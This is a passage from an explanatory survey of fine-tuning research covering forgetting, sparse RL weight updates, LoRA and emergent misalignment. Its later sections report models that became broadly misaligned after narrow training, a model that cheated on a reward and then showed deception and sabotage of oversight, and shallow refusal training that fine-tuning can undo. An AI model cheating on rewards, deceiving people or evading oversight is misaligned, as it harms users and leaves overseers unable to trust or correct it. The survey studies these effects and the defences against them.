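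In the four-task sequence, the model trained with the 5 percent teacher collapsed during the tool-use stage. It began to repeat the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer, and its scores all fell to almost zero. The maths and science prompts had asked for boxed answers, but the tool-use prompts hadn't. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the student overuses the command, the teacher starts to overuse it too, and the next update strengthens the pattern. Changing the order of the tasks only partly prevented the collapse. A moving teacher can't fully explain SDPO's forgetting, though, because the losses in the table occurred with a frozen teacher.

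### Unreliable tokens

Self-distillation applies a target to every token it trains on, including tokens that have little to do with the right answer. For models that reason before answering, Wang and colleagues normally trained only on the text after the reasoning. After maths training, including the reasoning lowered the AIME score from 56.4 to 38.1 percent. After tool-use training, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, including it raised the score on a second tool-use test from 76.0 to 80.6 percent.

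In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models with a teacher that had seen the full solution to each maths problem. This lowered all five models' scores on competition maths, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

The clearest comparison used Qwen3-1.7B as the student, with an average starting score of 37.2 percent. Learning from the larger Qwen3-8B on the student's own responses raised the score to 39.2 percent. In a second run, where the same teacher also saw the solution, the score fell to 35.0 percent. The student wrote its own responses in both runs, so the difference came from showing the teacher the solution. The tests had only 90 problems in total, but each model attempted every problem 16 times.

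A teacher that doesn't know the answer often raises the probability of words such as "wait" at points where the student might reconsider, but one that has read the solution lowers it. The student then learns to write shorter reasoning, even though it lacks the solution that lets the teacher safely skip those steps. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did about as well as before or better, but they did worse when allowed more than 30,000. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

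### When hints preserve old paths

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of when a hint is safe. They represent reasoning as a path through a graph. Most steps are routine, such as rearranging an equation, and the model can already take them. A few key steps, such as finding the right substitution, lead to the next stage of the problem, and the model rarely takes them at first.

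If the hint names only the key steps, self-distillation changes the model's choices only where those steps begin, and leaves the routine steps that older tasks rely on unchanged. SFT on a complete solution changes the choice at every step of that solution. If an old solution reaches the same point as the new one but takes a different next step, SFT drives the probability of the old path towards zero, while old paths that don't conflict with the new ones remain.

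The guarantee for self-distillation has two main conditions. Related tasks must not require different key steps from the same point, and the starting model must already be able to reach the points where the key steps begin. If the model's routine steps often lead it to the wrong point, SFT can correct those steps, but self-distillation leaves them unchanged.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation on probability problems preserved the model's performance on algebra, while SFT damaged it. Each hint changed the teacher's distribution at a single error, by at most 0.1 nats, so the updates were small and local by design, as the theory requires.

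A full solution in the teacher's prompt is a different kind of hint, because it can change the teacher's probabilities at almost any token. The milder effect of answer-only hints in Kaur and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this difference. The switch from boxed answers to tool calls also resembles the kind of conflict the theory rules out, if choosing an answer format counts as a key step.

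### A cheaper approximation

In *TMS* (trajectory-mixed supervision), Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model without a teacher, and without sampling during the final training run. They first run ordinary SFT, save ten checkpoints and sample a response to each prompt from every checkpoint, without using a program to check the responses. They then return to the starting model and run SFT again on a mixture of about 75 percent sampled responses and 25 percent original targets.

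Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored about the same on MATH after TMS (81.1 percent) as after ordinary SFT (80.3 percent). On a school science test outside the training tasks, the model scored 80.5 percent before training, 42.7 after SFT, 79.2 after TMS and 80.2 after GRPO. SFT on the starting model's responses alone brought the science score down to 51.8 percent, which fits the earlier finding that a fixed set of a model's own answers gives much less protection than fresh ones.

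### Choosing the text and the target

Unlike SFT, SDFT has the student write the text and uses a full distribution as the target for each token. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* introduced gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), which changes only the target. GCD uses the same kind of teacher as SDFT, but runs both teacher and student over the demonstration. The table gives accuracy on tool use after training, then the average on five general tests, in percent.

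| Model | Start | SFT | GCD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 71.1 / 57.7 | 60.8 / 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 | 35.1 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 65.0 / 61.2 | 63.9 / 59.1 |

Changing only the target, from SFT to GCD, improved tool use in all four models but raised the general average by less than a point. Changing the text as well, from GCD to SDFT, protected general abilities better in three of the four models, but all four learned less. The Llama model kept its general abilities but got worse at the task it was trained on. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes GCD as a rival to SDFT, and more tuning of SDFT might have narrowed the gap in learning.

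The source of the training text and the target set on it are therefore separate choices. In these runs, the softer target mainly helped the models learn, while training on their own text mainly helped them retain what they knew. Kaur and colleagues also found that a bad target can do harm even when the model wrote all of the text.

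## What changes inside the model

KL divergence compares what two models are likely to write. It doesn't measure how far training moved the weights, the billions of numbers in a model's matrices, which can change without affecting the output. For example, if one step in a network multiplies a signal by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, swapping the two weights leaves the output the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, did something similar to a real model. They rotated one matrix and undid the rotation in the matrix that receives its output. This changed the weights but left the model's responses the same.

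A small weight change can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose a weight multiplies an internal signal of 100, and the result is added to a token's logit. Raising the weight by 0.05 adds 5 to the logit and multiplies the token's odds by about 148. This may be why measures of weight change predicted forgetting much worse than KL divergence did in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy network.

### How many weights RL changes

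Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. By that test, RL and preference methods left 68.5 to 96.0 percent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

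They then repeated one DPO run and one RL run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Test scores rose slightly, and over 90 percent of the weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the first run. All of them ended within 0.0001, which the paper treats as evidence that the two models are nearly identical. But 0.0001 is 200 times the learning rate in those runs, and the learning rate is roughly the distance a weight moves in one step. Many weights might have been within 0.0001 of their final values before fine-tuning began.

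Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that weights stayed unchanged mainly because the model was trained on responses it was already likely to give. SFT on a model's own correct responses left 91 percent of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left about 7 percent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, had little effect. In the evidence on forgetting, the source of the responses also mattered more than the algorithm.

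But the public models also differed in learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00002 for two of the SFT models, against a median of 0.0000005 for the RL and preference models, so the training steps for those two SFT models were 10 and 40 times larger.

### Small steps and rounding

Step size matters because computers store weights with limited precision. Most developers use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. An RL step of 0.000003 is twenty times too small. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy in which such steps add up, and rounds that copy to 16 bits for each calculation. If it updates the 16-bit weights directly, rounding erases the small steps.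 *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training this way needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues removed most of it by raising the learning rate. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) followed five models step by step. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent kept the same 16-bit value. RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers have to use rates at which rounding hides most of the changes.

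RL therefore nudges nearly every weight instead of training a small, separate part of the model. The original researchers, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), now give much the same explanation in *Do We Need Adam?*, attributing the sparsity to tiny updates combined with rounding. They also compared two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the usual choice, enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. After RL on maths, AdamW had changed 8.7 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B by more than 0.00001, and SGD 0.01 percent. The models averaged 69.5 and 70.0 percent respectively on six tests. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of learning, since two runs can differ greatly in it and perform about equally well.

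RL also does not seem to need one particular set of weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random sparse subset is enough to match full RL, although sparser subsets need higher learning rates.

Rounding and learning rates don't account for every difference between SFT and RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same learning rate and amount of data for both and still found much larger weight changes after SFT. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token probabilities on competition maths instead of weights, and found that SFT changed them substantially at many more positions than RL did in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

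### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of each weight, as rounding error does. RL still left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT. They argue that the starting model determines where RL's changes fall, and that rounding only makes this underlying pattern visible.

The evidence includes five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. RL tended to change small weights and leave "principal" weights alone. Principal weights are the largest entries in the matrix when it is rebuilt from its strongest singular directions.

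Rounding could produce much of this pattern too. A large weight needs a larger update to reach the next 16-bit value, so small weights will change more often regardless of any bias in the training method. The overlap with principal weights fell further when the researchers excluded weights that were also small, which is what rounding would produce. They also rotated a layer's matrices without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap between runs in that layer fell to chance. They take this as proof that the model's geometry steers the updates, but a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so rounding could explain this result as well.

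Zhu and colleagues report two other results that don't depend on counting changed weights. First, SFT rotated the strongest directions and altered their strengths much more than RL did, including in two models with similar maths scores. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, had found nearly equal rotation in the matrix they plotted. Second, when Zhu and colleagues ran RL on selected weights only, training the principal half gave the slowest drift and worse accuracy, while training the small and non-principal weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed the full run.

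### Features that appear and disappear

Individual weights are hard to interpret, so some researchers study activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B using the same maths problems, SFT teacher and RL algorithm as Huan and colleagues.

To compare the results, they trained a separate network called a sparse crosscoder on activations from the middle layer of each model. A crosscoder describes the activations of two or more models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list. A feature is specific to SFT if the crosscoder uses it to rebuild the SFT model's activations but not the starting model's.

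The starting and fine-tuned models shared most features. SFT added many features and dropped many of the starting model's, while RL added and dropped few. The researchers also examined five checkpoints from each run and listed the 50 most distinctive features at each. Many features stayed on the SFT list from early in training, while the RL list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end.

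The comparison over time is the weaker of the two. Each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. SFT also used a learning rate fifty times that of RL. An early RL checkpoint hardly differs from the starting model, so its 50 "most distinctive" features may be mostly noise.

Next they looked for features that cause RL's gains outside maths. On five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the starting model did not, and kept the features that were much more active in the RL model on all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. They switched these features off in the RL model, then set them to a high value in the starting model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the selected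 questions from these five tests and from two others that were not used to choose the features.

| Intervention | Tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off in the RL model | five original tests | −14 to −46 | −20 to −44 |
| Off in the RL model | LogiQA / PIQA (new) | −25 / −18 | −24 / −12 |
| Amplified in the starting model | five original tests | +21 to +38 | +13 to +56 |
| Amplified in the starting model | LogiQA / PIQA (new) | +23 / +28 | +24 / +33 |

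Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting model already had the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthened a few features that use it. But the effects are hard to interpret because of how the questions were selected. The starting model had answered all of them incorrectly, so its score could only rise, and the RL model's could only fall. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, which is close to many of the gains in the table. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

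### Attention heads kept and lost

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched each model for a circuit, a set of heads that together produce its answers. The search runs the model on two versions of a question that differ, for example, in the molecule they mention. It then looks for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from one run to the other, also carry over the answer.

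| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Share of starting circuit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | 51.6% | |
| After SFT | 265 | 46.0% | about 52% |
| After RL | about 296 | 51.4% | about 68% |

These circuits are large enough to overlap substantially by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46 percent of the starting circuit, so the SFT model's 52 percent is only slightly above chance. The RL model's circuit includes 68 percent, compared with 51 percent for a random set of the same size. Running the search twice on the starting model would show how much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself.

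Rojas Nunez and colleagues began RL from the SFT model rather than the starting model, so their comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. If the figures are right, RL restored part of a circuit that SFT had disrupted, rather than preserving it from the start.

The RL model also forgot less than the SFT model despite having the larger KL(start‖tuned). The researchers measured this divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had measured it on the new one, so the result doesn't directly test their rule. It is another case where forgetting did not increase with output drift, though in a single small model.

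### Low-rank adaptation

Developers can also directly restrict how the weights change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze a model's matrices and train a small addition to each. The addition is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can use. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

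LoRA limits the rank of the weight change, but not its size or its effect on the outputs. Even a rank-1 change, if large enough, could make a model give the same answer to every prompt. A KL penalty instead allows every weight to change but discourages drift in the outputs on the training prompts.

Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that, in programming and maths, LoRA usually fell short of full fine-tuning on the new task but preserved more of the model's other abilities. John Schulman and Thinking Machines reported in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in SFT if the dataset was not too large for the added parameters. In RL, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. This difference makes sense because every token of a demonstration carries information, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response.

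Most of the gain from an ordinary RL update seems to come from its strongest direction. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that the changes to each matrix used nearly every available direction. But when *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's change, three models retained almost all of their gain on MATH.

Zhu and colleagues expect LoRA to match full RL at least in short runs, but they warn that not every LoRA variant that works in SFT should be carried over to RL. PiSSA, which starts from a weight matrix's strongest directions, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in 200-step RL runs on maths, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed sooner.

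Models with matching maths scores can still differ in other respects. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that the strongest direction accounts for only a small part of the total size of an RL update, and it attributes safety and robustness to the many weaker directions. If that is right, a rank-1 addition could reproduce what full RL teaches a model about maths without reproducing its effects on safety and robustness.

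## When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

In the reasoning experiments, SFT on maths made a model more willing to help with harmful requests, although none of its training data involved such requests. The change can be far larger when the training data are themselves harmful in some narrow way. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to questions about boredom or money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

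### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. No comments or variable names hinted at the flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6 percent were on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so the misalignment depended on the flaws, not just on training on code.

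Later studies found that apparently harmless training data can also cause some misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time before training, 1.3 percent after training on secure code and 4.0 percent after training on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on chemistry answers from a public question site caused some broad misalignment even when the answers were the most upvoted, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

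*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching sets of correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

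The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. This matters because the bad answers used for SFT came from a model instructed to be wrong, so SFT might simply copy that model's character. A reward is only a number, so it contains no such text to copy. When the reward came from real coding tasks that the model could cheat on, the researchers saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, found that learning to cheat in an RL environment raised misalignment on other tests.

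Results for smaller models depend on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became consistently misaligned across repeated runs, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But Kaczér and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues induced misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, using narrow datasets of bad advice. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, bad legal, medical and security advice produced misaligned answers 20 to 26 percent of the time, five or six times the rate for insecure code.

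All these rates come from language model judges. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or about everything. To see why training might push the model towards the second, suppose its tendency to give a bad answer is g + m on medical prompts and g on all others. Both weights start at zero, and fitting the data requires g + m = 4. The gradient on medical prompts is the same for both weights, so training raises each to 2. The model now gives bad medical advice, and its tendency to give bad answers on other prompts has risen to 2, half the level on medical prompts.

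The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 4, fits equally well but lies further from the start, at a distance of 4 compared with √8 (about 2.8) for the broad solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in real models. Kaczér and colleagues describe those results as showing that general misalignment takes smaller parameter changes than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

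A KL penalty can steer training to the narrow solution if it covers prompts outside medicine, where only the broad solution drifts. The two solutions behave alike on medical prompts, so a penalty there wouldn't favor either one. In the example, a penalty on non-medical prompts holds g near zero, so training has to raise m alone. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the spread of misalignment with a KL penalty, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty. Something similar would happen in the example, where half of the increase would go to g if further training without the penalty raised the sum of the two weights from 4 to 5.

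Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution without any penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate after lowering it, which might move the model to a different solution. Among runs that fitted the data equally well, none produced clearly less misalignment outside finance than the others. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

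Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful about stopping early. In seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 93 percent of the task, on average, by the last checkpoint that looked safe. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 of 40 in both of its runs. A checkpoint counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than the model trained on secure code, so a slightly misaligned checkpoint could still pass. Early stopping worked less often on medical data, where it prevented untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases.

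### Which prompts change most

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to an internal feature they call a toxic persona. Amplifying the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some of the reasoning models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that a change of persona should affect all prompts, but the actual effect is uneven. They used the starting model's activations to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the training data. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training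 content from advice into code, or the reverse, also cut misalignment by about half.

That correlation makes prediction look easier than it is. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides differences between individual prompts, and it comes from the layer that worked best. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. A shared feature that training strengthens most on nearby prompts could reconcile the two accounts, but a single feature can't explain all the results. When Li and colleagues took the direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

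Misalignment seems to spread more easily from one subject to another than from one type of task to another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others too, but misalignment spread less from tutoring to critique. A developer who trains a model on financial advice would therefore learn more from testing its medical advice than its summaries of financial news.

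### What a penalty costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared several safeguards that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. Their KL penalty discourages the model from diverging from its original version on the training data. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to learn it, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting trains the model with an instruction that it is an evil assistant, then drops the instruction. The last method mixes in 5 percent extra harmless chat examples, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the original model does.

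The first two columns below average results over four harmful datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. A good safeguard lowers the first number without lowering the second, since the aim is to let the model learn its narrow task, even an undesirable one, without changing its conduct elsewhere. The other columns give accuracy after training on harmless tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Safeguard | Misaligned elsewhere | Misaligned on the narrow task | Swapped operators | Faroese questions | Maths with RL |
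|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 66.3 |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random chat examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 | not tested |

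With a coefficient of 0.1, the KL penalty removed over 90 percent of the misalignment outside the narrow task but nearly halved how much of the task the model learned. At 0.03, the model learned almost the whole task, but 10.7 percent of its answers elsewhere were misaligned. At 0.3, the misalignment elsewhere disappeared, but the model failed to learn most of the task.

The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied widely. It slightly improved answers to questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and reduced the gain in maths by three points. But it completely prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. The original model assigns a high probability to a different answer on these problems, so every correct answer counts as drift.

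The formula alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. If the original model gives a needed token a probability of 0.001, learning that token lowers the ordinary loss by up to 6.9, while the penalty adds at most about 0.7. The run may have been too short, or the software may have scaled the penalty and the loss differently. Either way, a coefficient of 0.1 may have a different effect in another program.

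Persona steering limited the spread of misalignment best, but in RL on maths it left the model far below its starting score. In SFT, adding selected chat examples worked best overall. However, each SFT score comes from a single run, and the misalignment test had only eight questions, each in three formats.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows the same kind of trade-off when students learn from a misaligned teacher under KL penalties of different strengths. The strongest KL penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.6 to 3.6 percent but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 points. A penalty on drift along one internal direction, applied only outside a tolerated range, reduced misaligned answers to 6.5 percent with no loss of accuracy, although the result varied considerably between runs.

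Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, also restrained the model's internal features. They found 20 features that could both cause and repair misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then added a training penalty that applied only when those features moved in the harmful direction. Across six narrow datasets, this cut misalignment outside the narrow task by 93 percent and performance on the task by 4 percent, a better trade-off than a KL penalty. But misalignment returned when training continued for more passes through the data. Their tests suggest that the model had learned to use other features in the same part of the network.

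### Drift in the first few tokens

A KL penalty usually treats every position in a response alike, but the effects of safety training are concentrated at the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-trained and raw versions of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They ran both versions over the same harmful answers and calculated KL(safety-trained‖raw) for the next token at each position. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

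The first few tokens of a response decide whether the model refuses. The safety-trained Llama began 96 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful responses to 69 percent of the same requests, but to only 2 to 16 percent when the researchers started its response with a refusal phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, and safety training mainly had to teach it to begin one.

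Neither SFT nor RL gives the model much reason to learn more than to refuse in its first words. In SFT, people who write demonstrations don't start to answer a dangerous request and then refuse halfway through. In RL, a model that always refuses in its first words almost never samples the harmful text that could follow a different opening, so the reward has almost no effect on that text.

Later fine-tuning can easily undo a change that depends on so few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed restraining changes to the first five tokens more strongly. Their method multiplies the SFT gradient for each token by 2σ(βₜ · Δ), where Δ is the logarithm of the token's original probability divided by its current one, and βₜ sets the strength of the restraint at position t. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its original value. They used βₜ = 2 for the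 second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that. Once a target token's probability has doubled, the multiplier is 0.4 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.97 for later ones.

They tested the method on ordinary customisation of the Llama chat model. Before customisation, 1.5 percent of the model's responses were harmful. The harmful columns give the percentage of harmful responses. The task score for maths is the percentage of correct answers. For summaries and database queries, it is the word overlap with a reference answer, out of 100.

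| Training data | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: restrained | Task: SFT | Task: restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restraint preserved most of the refusals with little downside, except in maths. Gemma stayed below 3 percent even with ordinary SFT, so its results provide little evidence about whether the method is needed.

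Work from 2026 still constrains only some tokens, but often chooses them by meaning instead of position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to a set of safety-related tokens and weights the most important ones more heavily. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) constrains the logits of such tokens but warns that token constraints alone may not be enough. Other work tries to make safety training affect more of the response in the first place. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the difference persisted well beyond the opening words.

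Protecting refusals alone is unlikely to prevent emergent misalignment. If a person asked for ten ways to make money, the original model would have given a list too. The harm is in the list's contents, which may come long after the fifth token and include no words associated with refusing.

### The choice of prompts and reference

A KL penalty directly protects behaviour only on the prompts used to compute it. Any protection elsewhere is a side effect of changing the shared parameters less, which also limits learning. In one variant, Kaczér and colleagues extended the protection to other prompts by mixing the original model's answers to harmless general requests into the harmful training data. SFT on these answers minimises KL(reference‖tuned) on those requests, so it acts as a KL penalty outside the training domain. With half as many of these examples as harmful ones, the rate of misaligned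 answers elsewhere fell from 18.8 to 0.5 percent, and the model still learned the narrow task in full.

But the judge still found about 13 percent of the model's general answers incoherent, compared with 18 percent without a safeguard and 1 percent with the KL penalty on the training data. The added requests were also ordinary chat, much like the test questions, so good results on those questions don't guarantee that the model still refuses dangerous requests or behaves well when it operates software tools.

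The penalty also tends to preserve the reference model's behavior, good or bad. Kaczér and colleagues say they presume their original model is aligned. A developer couldn't presume this of a version of GPT-4o without safety training that Wang and colleagues tested, which gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of their test prompts before any harmful fine-tuning. If a bad answer and a good one earn the same reward, the optimal model under the penalty gives them in the same ratio as the reference model.

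The KL penalty does little to stop a developer from removing a rare fault. Removing a bad answer that the reference gives 7 percent of the time adds only 0.07 nats to KL(tuned‖reference), while removing one that it gives 90 percent of the time adds 2.3 nats. A penalty towards a badly misaligned model therefore makes it harder to repair. A misaligned teacher causes a similar problem in distillation. On-policy data reduce forgetting, but Askin and colleagues found that students became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and a misaligned teacher only scored their tokens.

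Without such a pull, repair can be quick. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples, and Askin and colleagues restored good behaviour with aligned data from almost any subject and task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its first repairs also seemed to work almost at once, but much of that speed came from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. With the lengths matched, further narrow training could make the repaired models misaligned again.
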